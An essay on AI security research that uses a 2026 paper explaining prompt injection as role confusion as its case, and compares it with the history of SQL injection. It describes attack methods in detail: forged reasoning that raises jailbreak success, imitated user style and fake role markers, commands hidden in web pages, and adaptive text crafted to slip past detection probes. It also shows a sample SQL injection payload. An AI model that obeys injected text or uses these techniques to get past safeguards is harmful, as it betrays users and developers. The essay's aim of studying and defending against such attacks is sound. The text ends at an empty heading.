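# Explaining a Vulnerability Without Offering a Defense: When It Counts as Progress in AI Safety Research

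## What counts as an explanation, an attack or a defense

Much of AI safety research studies how AI systems fail, especially under deliberate attack. Researchers find attacks, work out why they succeed, and build defenses against them. A single paper often does only one of these. A paper that stops at the explanation leaves readers knowing why a whole family of systems is open to attack but still unable to protect any of them.

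A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages as one stream of text, with tags marking where each part came from. Attackers get around the tags with prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it came from someone with authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the problem to one cause. Models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, not by its tag, so they may treat a command on a web page as the user's if it sounds like the user. The researchers tested this account on several models. They proposed no fix, and left cleaner boundaries between sources and the detection of injected text as open questions.

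The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, accepted the paper. A reviewer against accepting it could point out that it contains a new attack, which works on models that resist older ones, but no defense that developers can install. A reviewer in favor could answer that developers who don't know the cause of a vulnerability can only train a model on attacks they have already seen, and must train it again for each new one. Some of this disagreement is about values, but a good part of it comes from judging one kind of claim by the kind of evidence that suits another.

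### Vulnerability classes, attacks and defenses

A vulnerability class is a family of failures that share a cause, rather than one attack on one system. Software security has a settled version of this distinction. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types, has an entry for "out-of-bounds write", in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a flaw of that type in a specific product gets an identifier in a separate list.

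The catalogue also sorts its entries by how abstract they are. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a "class weakness", such as uncontrolled resource consumption, as a very general type of mistake, and a "base weakness" as one with enough detail for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. An explanation of a failure in AI can be judged in a similar way, because it may contain no fix and still be specific enough that somebody could work toward one.

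An attack is a procedure for producing the failure on purpose. Researchers usually measure it by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Besides prompt injections, the best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets them wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines adversarial examples without requiring the change to be small.

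Attack papers differ a good deal in how much readers learn from them. Many are about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for the blog track of ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), Rando complained that too many of these papers raise the success rate of a known trick by a few points. Rando thinks the ones worth writing uncover a new vulnerability that helps people understand how the security of language models fails, so by this standard a good attack paper already does some explaining.

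A defense is a method that prevents, detects or limits a class of vulnerabilities. It comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, claims about a defense often can't be falsified. An attack outside the threat model may be useful research, but it does not break the defense, because the defense was not claimed to withstand it.

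One input that breaks a system is enough to show that the system is vulnerable, but to show that a defense works, its designers must show that no input allowed by the threat model breaks it. Carlini and colleagues express this through the worst-case loss. For an input x with correct label y, this is the largest value of the model's error L(f(x′), y) over all altered versions x′ within a small distance ε of x. These maximum values are then averaged over inputs. Any attack gives a lower bound on the maximum, while a defense's designers claim an upper bound. Researchers usually can't compute the maximum exactly.

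So defenders approximate, and their best approximation is a determined attempt to break their own work. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds to this definition that the attacker starts once the defense is completely specified and is limited only by the threat model. Older attacks are a weak test because their inventors tuned them against something else. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a mitigation to try to break it too, and observe that the difficulty of doing so leads to less rigorous evaluations.

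An explanatory contribution is a paper whose main claim explains why a vulnerability class exists, whether or not the paper offers a remedy. A defensive contribution is a paper whose main claim is that a method prevents, detects or limits the class. Many papers do some of both, so these definitions classify each paper by its main claim.

### Conceptual, statistical and internal explanations

Explanations of AI failures come at different levels. A conceptual explanation identifies a conflict or a gap in what developers require of the system. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives one for refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It identifies competing objectives as one source of failure. The model has also learned to follow instructions, and an attacker can write a request that puts this goal in conflict with refusing.

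In a statistical explanation, the cause of the vulnerability is in the data. For example, the training set may have had too few examples for a learning method to find the right rule. A different network trained on the same examples would then probably fail too.

An internal explanation identifies something inside the network, such as a feature or a circuit. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out one step of the computation. Researchers often look for features with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to read out what they encode. Ye and colleagues built their account using probes that measure which source the model represents a passage as coming from.

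All three can be true of the same failure, but they direct a developer's attention to different places and need different experiments to support them.

### Explaining as saying what would change

The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an influential account of what separates an explanation from a plausible story. On his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E, and to explain E is to say how E would have been different if C had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a formal version, in which an explanation needs a true causal generalization E = f(C) and the actual value of C, from which E follows. The same f must also give the value E would have taken under other values of C.

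This requirement excludes irrelevant facts. For example, if a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, the pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses two cases to show why an intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that it may affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. A low barometer reading goes along with storms because low air pressure produces both, but pushing the needle down doesn't start a storm. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug may speed their recovery because they expect to get better, so giving the drug is not a surgical intervention.

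Much of the evidence about AI systems shows that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. In one set of attacks, Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning in the user's message. The forgeries that a probe scored as most like the model's own reasoning succeeded 90% of the time, while those with the lowest scores succeeded 9% of the time. Some other property of the text could drive both the score and the success, so they also tested the effect of style directly. They had another model reword the forgeries, keeping the argument but dropping the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

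A successful attack is harder to classify because it is already a kind of intervention, in which someone changes the input and the output changes. But it answers only one what-if question. Suppose a string of odd characters makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attacker has learned that adding the string causes the failure, but not which characters matter, whether very different strings would also work, or what change to the model would have prevented the failure. Medicine has the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomized trial can show that a drug brings about recovery while its mechanism of action remains unknown.

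A mechanistic explanation goes further by identifying the parts or steps that produce a failure and what would change the outcome if altered. Philosophers disagree about how much detail it needs. The original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse included a role for channels that open and close in the cell membrane but didn't describe how they work at the molecular level, so the philosopher Carl Craver considered it only a "mechanism sketch". Others reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

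Woodward's critics have raised a related worry. If an explanation improves with every further what-if question it lets us answer, then the lowest-level explanation is always best, and an internal explanation is always better than a conceptual one. That would be poor advice for a developer, who would learn very little about what to change from a list of a billion network weights.

Explanations also differ in how widely they hold, which Woodward calls invariance. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but the law fails if the spring is stretched too far. An explanation of an AI failure could likewise hold for today's models but not for their successors, which would make it narrow but still true within its range.

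A longstanding objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular, because it explains causation in terms of interventions, which are themselves causes. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Making Things Happen* raises this objection against the theory as an analysis of what causal claims mean, but accepts Woodward's defense when the theory is a guide to testing those claims, which is how a peer reviewer would use it.

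### An invented example: the filter that misses 30%

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A company runs a filter to keep harmful documents out of a public archive.

An attack paper reports, for example, that 300 of the 1,000 harmful documents submitted got through, an attack success rate of 30%. To support this figure, the paper needs a fair sample, a clear standard for "harmful", and enough detail for someone else to get the same count, but it doesn't need a theory.

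An explanatory paper then proposes that the filter processes only the first 100 words of each document. If so, the miss rate should depend on where the harmful passage is. The researchers sort the same documents by the position of that passage. The filter missed 10 of the 700 documents with the passage in the first 100 words (1.4%) and 290 of the 300 where it came later (97%).

The fit is good, but so far it is only a correlation. People who put a harmful passage late in a document may also phrase it more carefully, and the filter may miss careful phrasing wherever it appears. To test this, the researchers take 200 documents with late passages, 194 of which had got through the filter, and move each passage to the top without changing its wording. Only 4 then get through. Cutting and pasting might itself leave traces that set off the filter, so as a control they also cut each passage out and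 paste it back in the same place. Of these documents, 193 get through, so the editing itself makes almost no difference.

Careful phrasing has been ruled out, but another explanation remains. The filter may process whole documents but have learned to ignore late text because too few of its training examples had harmful passages near the end. This explanation also predicts that moving a passage to the top will expose it. To distinguish it from a hard limit on how much text the filter receives, the researchers can check how the miss rate changes around word 100. A hard limit should make the rate jump right at that word, while a learned tendency would more likely make it rise gradually. Or they can retrain the filter on more documents with late harmful passages, which should help if the training data is the problem and do nothing if the later words never reach the filter.

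As a defense, the company extends the window to 1,000 words, which reduces the misses on the original documents from 300 to 20. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the defense works, because nobody wrote those documents to evade the longer window. When an adaptive attacker puts 1,000 harmless words at the top of each document, the miss rate rises to 95%.

Suppose the company instead runs the filter separately on every 100-word stretch. Padding stops working, so attackers scatter the harmful content to keep any single stretch from looking bad. The change also harms legitimate users. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless stretches, and its errors are independent, then a harmless document of ten stretches has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being wrongly blocked. Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate such drawbacks together with robustness.

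The explanation is still correct. The filter did process only 100 words, and anyone who understood that could have foreseen that padding would defeat a longer window too. A reviewer who marked the explanatory paper down because the obvious remedy failed would be judging it by a claim it never made. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a successful defense as an explanation. If the company had retrained its filter and the misses had gone away, that would have been a useful defense, but it would not have shown that anybody knew why the old filter failed.

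### Who decides, and what depends on it

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, where submissions are reviewed by other researchers, many of them authors themselves. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires every submission to nominate at least one author as a reviewer. At ICML (2026), reviewers score a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Authors can reply, and an area chair oversees the discussion. None of the four scales is for defenses, so each reviewer has to decide where a missing defense counts, if at all.

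Employers, funders and other researchers treat acceptance at a conference as a mark of quality. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested only defenses that one of three leading conferences had accepted, because independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. ICML warns in its instructions that unprofessional reviews can drive students out of the field and deprive the community of promising ideas. Even when reviews are polite, a student who expects reviewers to mark down an explanation without a remedy has good reason to add a weak defense or study something else.

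## Prompt injection explained as role confusion

Ye and colleagues did neither, and ICML accepted their paper anyway. They first posted it in March 2026, which gave other groups seven months by October to check the explanation and try to build on it.

### What role tags are for

A model receives text as a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software adds the tags, which name roles. The usual roles are system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the working that many models write before they reply) and tool (web pages, files and other content a program fetches). Each tag should change how the model handles the text inside it. A model should carry out the user's requests and build on its own reasoning, but treat tool text as information, not as commands.

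Attackers usually can't produce a genuine tag, because tags contain special tokens reserved for the software. If somebody types the same characters, a well-configured system turns them into several ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could therefore identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and checking the role name that follows that token. This method is secure, and easy enough for a two-layer network.

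In ordinary training data, though, the tag and the style of the text nearly always agree. Text in user tags sounds like a person asking for something, and text in tool tags looks like a web page or a table of data. A model that relies on style will therefore do about as well in training as one that relies on tags. Ye and colleagues think models mostly learned to rely on style, and they compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and speech without checking any ID. The guess is usually right, but it fails when someone deliberately dresses as a member of another profession.

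Earlier studies had already shown that models often fail to rank their sources properly. They left open whether a model recognizes a command on a web page as tool text and follows it anyway, or mistakes it for the user's. In the first case, developers need to train the model to respect the ranking. That training can't work reliably in the second case, because the model would apply the ranking to the wrong source. To find out which happens, the researchers needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text.

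### How the role probes work

They built what they call role probes. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary, non-conversational web text and made a copy of each passage for every role, wrapped in that role's tags. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its hidden state at each token of the passage, excluding the tags. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer of the network.

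The probe then learns to predict the tag from the hidden state. For a hidden state h, it gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where w_r and b_r are numbers learned for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score (the paper's name for it is "CoTness", after "chain of thought"), and the probability for the user role is its user score.

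Using identical copies matters because a probe trained on real conversations could have learned that questions are user text and never picked up the effect of the tag. When every copy has the same words, the probe can distinguish them only by the tag's effect on the hidden state. The researchers also added random filler in places so that a token's position wouldn't reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and then on real conversations, which were not in its training data.

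### One conversation under three sets of tags

The main demonstration uses gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect, and a conversation about growing tomatoes. The researchers scored the conversation with its correct tags, then with no tags, then with everything, including the model's reasoning and replies, wrapped in user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

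| Tags on the conversation | Reasoning text: reasoning score | User text: user score | Assistant text: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 82% | 75% | 92% |
| All marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The scores barely changed when the tags were removed, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Something else in the text was producing the same internal pattern, and the obvious candidate is the writing style. The last row is closer to a real injection because the tags and the style conflict. There, the reasoning text was tagged as the user's but got a user score of only 2%.

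One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put the text in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. Text written by users still had a user score of 76% to 88%, and its tool score stayed below 20% in every model. Compared with the correct tags, the wrong tags lowered the user score of the same text from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b, but by only three points in the larger gpt-oss-120b.

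In a plain-language version of the paper, Ye and colleagues add that every model they tested cleanly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer did so for reasoning. The most striking results about reasoning come from gpt-oss-20b, which they found unusually good at separating all the roles.

### From role scores to successful attacks

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers relied on their forged-reasoning attack to show that the roles affect behavior. In this attack, the planted text argues that the model should comply. Models are supposed to act on their own reasoning without arguing it through again, so they should treat text that passes for their reasoning the same way. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack raised the success rate from near zero to about 60%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which is hard to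 explain if the arguments were persuading the models. The forgeries had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

In the rewording test, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and smaller changes had smaller effects. Changing only the sentence structure lowered the rate to 26%, replacing a single two-word phrase lowered it to 42%, and changing the pronouns hardly mattered (58%). The changes that lowered the reasoning score most generally also reduced the attack's success most. This pattern is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison because a rival explanation would have to account for all of the results.

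The rise in success from 9% to 90% across levels of the reasoning score partly repeats the rewording result. The 626 attempts consist of 313 forgeries, each in an original and a reworded version, and the reworded ones have low scores and mostly fail. But rewording can't explain the whole rise. The original forgeries succeeded 61% of the time as a group, so 90% success in the top band means that the score also separates stronger forgeries from weaker ones.

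Users don't share one style, so for ordinary prompt injections the researchers had to change the represented role another way. They wrote 212 framings for the same malicious command. Some explicitly labeled the text as coming from the user, others as coming from a tool, and many imitated the message formats of various chat systems. In 1,000 trials, an agent (a model that can use tools) had to summarize a web page with one of the framed commands hidden in it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command had the lowest user scores and 70% when it had the highest.

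The user score still had a strong effect on attack success in a regression that controlled for the role each framing declared. This is evidence against the possibility that framings that mention the user are better attacks for some unrelated reason. The coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

All of these interventions change the text rather than directly changing the model's representation of the role. In Woodward's terms, they are not fully surgical, because rewording a forgery could weaken it for reasons unrelated to roles. This is less of a concern because two quite different changes, one to the style and one to the declared source, gave the same pattern. A stricter test would keep the text fixed, edit the role signal inside the network, and check whether the model still complied.

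### What the paper left open

The researchers acknowledge that they probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and that larger ones may differ. Their probes are also linear, which assumes that each role corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. They defend this assumption by noting that genuine tags, imitated style and plain declarations all moved the same scores, and that the scores predicted which attacks would work.

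Ye and colleagues list four open problems about prompt injection. The first is whether other families of attack also depend on role confusion, and the second is how training or design could separate roles cleanly. The third is whether developers could use the probes to check if a defense changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more attack patterns. The fourth is whether a mismatch between a passage's true role and its represented role could reveal an injection before the model acts. They come closest to offering a remedy in their ICML summary for the public, which describes the framework as a set of tools "to measure and address" the flaw.

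The researchers think existing defenses work mainly because models memorize attacks. According to the plain-language version, by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly withstand forged reasoning, but seemed to do so by distrusting text that sounds like reasoning. The researchers consider this a safety problem too, because a model that second-guesses its own reasoning may stop acting on it, which would make the reasoning less useful for predicting what the model will do. This part of the argument has weaker support than the rest, since outsiders can't run probes on closed models and have to judge from what the models write.

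The paper presents evidence that models identify the source of text by more than style, although readers often overstate its claim by saying that models go by style alone. The agent experiment depends on plain declarations of a source, and in another experiment gpt-oss-20b identified system text largely by position. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt about 100 tokens in. The prompt got a system score of around 5%, while untagged text at the very beginning came close to 100%. That may explain why developers' instructions lose force as they get longer. The abstract encourages the style-only reading because it describes models as recognizing sources by how text sounds and mentions neither position nor declarations.

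### How the public received it

The paper reached a wide audience after its plain-language version appeared in June. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, praised the readable format and wished every paper had one. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, called the work fascinating and quoted its conclusion at length. Neither complained that it contained no defense. In July, the technology site Hackaday covered it under a headline about the attack. Papp (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Spoofing Targets Reasoning AI Models*, mentioned the explanation, but as the reason for "a powerful attack".

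The paper shows that current models are bad at telling their own text from untrusted text, and the researchers ask how training could fix this. Willison also took the paper to confirm that models cannot tell the two apart, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

A commenter on Schneier's blog made the more substantial objection that even a model much better at recognizing roles would sometimes be fooled, as people are by fraudsters. He took the paper to imply that better role perception would end the constant patching of new attacks, but Ye and colleagues say only that a robust defense requires it. His objection does point to a gap, because a model could correctly identify a passage as coming from a web page and still be persuaded by it.

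### Structure as well as style

Edelman and colleagues studied attacks that impersonate the user, which they call role spoofing. Their injections imitated both the content and the usual formatting of a user's message. To separate impersonation from other failures, they also measured how often each model carried out the same malicious task when the user asked for it directly. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the direct requests and 29.7% of the injected ones, so the source of the request made almost no difference. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 complied somewhat less often with injected requests (22.0%) than with direct ones (34.8%). The test favored the attacker, who could insert any text into a tool's output unfiltered, but it showed the problem in leading closed models that Ye and colleagues could not probe.

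The next experiment tested content and structure cues separately. The researchers showed a model a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. In one version, they made the content misleading by running several real messages from different roles together inside a single message. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, so that the content gave no hint, and added fake markers to suggest a change of speaker. Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Models evidently rely on different mixtures of cues, and few seem to use the secure method.

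To see how a mixture like this might arise, Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer network on artificial conversations, first with mostly unlabeled text, as in the early training of real models, and then with properly tagged conversations. At that stage the network relied on content and ignored fake structure. They then trained it to resist misleading content. It learned to rely on structural cues instead, but it did not distinguish real markers from fake ones, so fake structure now fooled it. An attack that combined both kinds of cue worked nearly as well as before.

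The result held in a full-sized model. Both kinds of attack completely fooled Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained one copy against misleading content and another against fake markers, and each became very good at resisting new attacks of the kind it had trained on. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content raised accuracy on a few types of fake marker, to at most 36.2%, but did not improve it on imitations of the model's own format.

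This supports the warning about memorized defenses and adds a reason for it. Several methods of identifying roles work equally well on ordinary training data, so that data doesn't favor the secure one. Penalizing one insecure method can push the model toward another. In the terms of the previous section, Ye and colleagues gave an internal explanation of what goes wrong, and Edelman and colleagues added a statistical explanation of why models end up that way.

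They also describe the earlier paper as hypothesizing that models determine roles "from style alone". The position and declaration results show that this is too strong. More than half of the 212 framings imitated the message formats of chat systems, which Edelman and colleagues would count as structure. But the March paper did not test structure separately from content, or show that the balance between them varies from model to model.

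The genuine tags also mattered more than it suggested. A month earlier, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, had studied systems that handle special tokens less carefully, so an attacker who types the characters of a tag can get a real special token into the model's input. They kept the text of each injection the same and changed only whether its forged tags reached the model as special tokens or as ordinary ones. With ordinary tokens, attack success fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open models, a drop that style can't explain because the text was identical.

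On the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points. That model could still recognize the forged turn by reasoning about its text, and when the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. So a special token can have a strong effect on its own, even though style can override a genuine tag in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

The central claim still holds. Models misattribute text, attackers exploit this, and the error is visible inside the network before the model responds. But the finding that style dominates now applies only to some models and some kinds of text. This correction matters to developers because someone who thought the paper was about style alone might train a model to ignore user-like wording in web pages and leave it vulnerable to fake formatting.

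### Turning the probe into a detector

Detection, which the paper had left as an open question, was tested twice in October. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five methods of detecting injections from a model's internal state. They ran 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts through each of two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, and separated the attacks that the model followed from those it didn't. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

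One of the five methods was an adapted role probe, which measured how closely the outside text resembled system text. (Ye and colleagues had used user and reasoning scores for their attacks.) The probe scored 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.802 and 0.757 on Gemma. The role-confusion account predicts this pattern, since an attack that fails to pass as privileged text should look more like ordinary data. PIShield, a detector trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones, showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, with 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. This may be because a blatant injection is easy both to detect and to refuse.

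The adapted probe was a mediocre detector, scoring 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma across all attacks. Another method, Attention Tracker, did better even on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. It measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, which requires no theory of roles.

To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that present the hidden command as authoritative, which alone might make them look like system text. These versions make up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen, where the gap between successful and failed attacks is much wider, so they probably didn't produce the gap. The study is small, with two models and one prompt format, and Gupta and Tembey call their version of the role probe exploratory.

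High detection scores can also mislead. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined a common way of training and testing injection probes on agents. A simple classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without looking inside the model. At their default setting, the standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of comparable moments in conversations with no injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data lowered that to between 4% and 27% in applications the probes had trained on. Ye and colleagues took the same precaution when they put identical text in different tags.

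Edelman and colleagues came closest to a usable detector. They first asked the model who had sent each passage. The answers were accurate unless the injection included instructions on what to answer. In that case, one of the two models they tested almost never revealed the attack, and the other revealed it only a quarter of the time. They then tried role probes. The software that runs a model always has the true role of each message, so if the probe finds user-like text inside a tool's output, something is wrong.

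Edelman and colleagues' main change was to train the probes on whole artificial conversations instead of the single tagged passages Ye and colleagues had used. The probes worked best when the messages consisted of random tokens, which have no style for a probe to learn. These probes separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly, including on the injections that had defeated the direct question. They did better than both probes trained on actual injections and the best of more than 100 configurations of a probe in the original style. The comparison looked only at settings that flagged at most 1% of harmless cases, which matters for an agent that handles large amounts of harmless text.

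The method adds very little computation, but it needs access to the model's hidden states, so only whoever runs the model can use it. It also detects only role spoofing, so it would miss an injection that persuades the model without posing as anybody, which is roughly what the commenter on Schneier's blog had in mind. Injections that defeat a direct question are also not the same as attacks designed against the probe itself. As Kale and Vishwanath note, an attacker who knows about the probe can optimize the text until the hidden states look harmless, and such adaptive attacks have defeated many defenses for image classifiers.

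## SQL injection and the separation of commands from data

Web developers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. Their programs inserted text typed by strangers into database commands, and the databases ran some of that text as instructions. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. Its cause is well understood and it has a fix that works, so its history can show how much the explanation contributed to the fix.

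### How user text becomes part of a command

Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, give the example of an online shop that shows customers their saved credit cards. The customer chooses a card type, which the shop stores as a number, and the shop's program pastes that number into a database query. For a customer named John and card type 2, the query is:

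```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
```

The database returns the card number from every row where the name is John and the type is 2. Suppose someone submits `2 OR 1=1` instead of a number. The program pastes that in too:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1
```

SQL applies AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it has John's name and card type 2, or if 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, every row qualifies, and the shop displays all its customers' card numbers. The programmer thought of the input as a value, but the database received a single string with nothing to mark which characters came from the customer.

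Filtering the input for dangerous characters, an obvious defense, doesn't protect the shop in the example. SQL puts text values between single quotation marks, and an attacker needs another quotation mark to break out of them. Many programs, including the shop's, therefore double each quotation mark in the input, which makes the database treat it as an ordinary apostrophe. But the shop's query inserts a number, which has no quotation marks around it, so the attacker has none to break out of. Banning the character would fail for the same reason, and would also reject names like O'Brian.

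### From the first description to a definition

The first public description of SQL injection, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), appeared on Christmas Day 1998 in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. It explained how visitors to a website could "piggyback" commands onto the site's queries to Microsoft's database server. A colleague had told Microsoft, which by this account replied that it was not a problem. The article recommended doubling quotation marks and checking that numeric inputs were numbers. It said the best protection, though, was to keep the commands on the database server and pass the user's text to them as parameters. This was a version of the eventual fix, but the article listed it last and did not explain why it was better than the other tips.

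In February 2000, the advisory *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) described taking over a security website's discussion forum. It traced the weakness to turning data into readable text that the database must then parse, which makes it hard to tell commands from data. This is very nearly the modern diagnosis, but the advisory still recommended filtering everything, with separate functions for text, numbers and table names. In a follow-up five days later, rain forest puppy described the issue more vaguely as "unexpected user data".

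Other readers of the same mailing list suggested better remedies. Two days after the advisory, one recommended placeholders, question marks that stand for values in a query. Setzer (2000), in *DBI bind values*, agreed that placeholders were useful, but valued them for their simplicity and speed, and described them as a way to escape special characters automatically. Later that month, another reader claimed that commands stored on the server made the attack impossible. Smith (2000) replied that stored commands gave no protection if the programmer called them by pasting user text into a string, and advised using queries with placeholders, called parameterized queries, for all access to data.

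In 2006, Su and Wassermann gave what they describe as the first formal definition of the attack. It relies on the parse tree, a diagram of how the parts of a command fit together. In the shop's normal query, an AND at the top of the condition joins two comparisons, and the customer's 2 is the whole right-hand side of one of them. In the altered query, an OR is at the top, and the customer's text is split across its two branches. The 2 still belongs to the card-type comparison, but `1=1` forms a new condition beside everything the programmer wrote. No node in the tree contains all of the customer's text and nothing else.

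In the general case, a program combines fixed strings with inputs i₁, …, iₙ, each of which may first pass through a filter f, to produce a query q. The programmer chooses a set U of grammatical forms that inputs may take, such as numbers or text values. The query q is an injection attack if

- q has a valid parse tree, and
- for at least one input iₖ, no node of a kind in U covers exactly the text fₖ(iₖ).

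Under this definition, whether an input is an attack depends on its place in the query and on what the programmer meant to allow, not on a list of dangerous words. "DROP TABLE employee" deletes a table as a standalone command but is harmless as a text value inside quotation marks. Bugzilla, a system for tracking software bugs, lets users save whole search conditions, so a condition that is always true can be a legitimate input there. The definition can be too strict for a program that expects the user to supply both a comparison sign and a number, as in "> 5", because it may classify every input as an attack. Su and Wassermann had never seen a real program in which no input could be valid.

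Su and Wassermann turned their definition into a defense called SQLCHECK, which marks where each input begins and ends, parses the query with the marks in place, and blocks it if an input extends beyond its allotted place. They proved that this method catches exactly the attacks in their definition. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, it blocked all 18,424 attacks per language and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries. However, nobody had designed those attacks to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann pointed out that an attacker could find the secret marks by trying every combination, and they described how to prevent this.

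### Why parameterized queries remove the cause

Parameterized queries keep inputs in their place without a separate checker. For the shop, they work as follows:

1. The program sends the database the command with a question mark in place of each value: `SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?`
2. The database parses and validates the command and prepares a plan for running it, as described in HCL's *PREPARE statement*, a page from a database manual. The parse tree is now complete, and each question mark is a leaf.
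3. The program sends the values separately.
4. The database runs the plan with those values. If a customer submits `2 OR 1=1`, the database looks for a card type with that odd name and finds none, or reports an error because the value isn't a number.

The customer's text never reaches the parser, so it cannot change the structure of the command. Unlike a filter, this method does not depend on anticipating every way an attacker could break out of the data. Some software libraries only imitate the process by escaping the values and pasting them into the command. They offer weaker protection because a mistake in the escaping can bring the flaw back.

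Placeholders can't stand for the name of a table or column, as HCL's *Execute statements with input parameters* explains. The PacketStorm forum used a table name from the web address in a query, so that query would have needed another defense, such as a fixed list of permitted names.

### Did the diagnosis produce the fix?

Placeholders for query parameters existed before SQL injection was diagnosed. The 1992 SQL standard specified question marks for parameters six years before the *Phrack* article, in a passage quoted by Haese (2007) in *qmark is standard SQL?*. Su and Wassermann also treat placeholders, which they call bind variables, as an existing technique.

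The diagnosis gave programmers a reason to choose placeholders over the alternatives, because it explained why filters kept failing and why placeholders would not. In 2000, Setzer had seen placeholders as a tidier way to escape text, and on that view a programmer with a careful filter had little to gain from them. Databases already supported placeholders, so a reviewer would have had little reason to reject the PacketStorm advisory for lacking a new defense.

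The formal theory's contribution is harder to judge. Smith gave the right advice six years before Su and Wassermann published their definition, and programmers could have learned it from practical experience without the theory. The definition helped most clearly in evaluating defenses, which researchers had previously judged mainly by examples and informal arguments.

### The flaw after the fix

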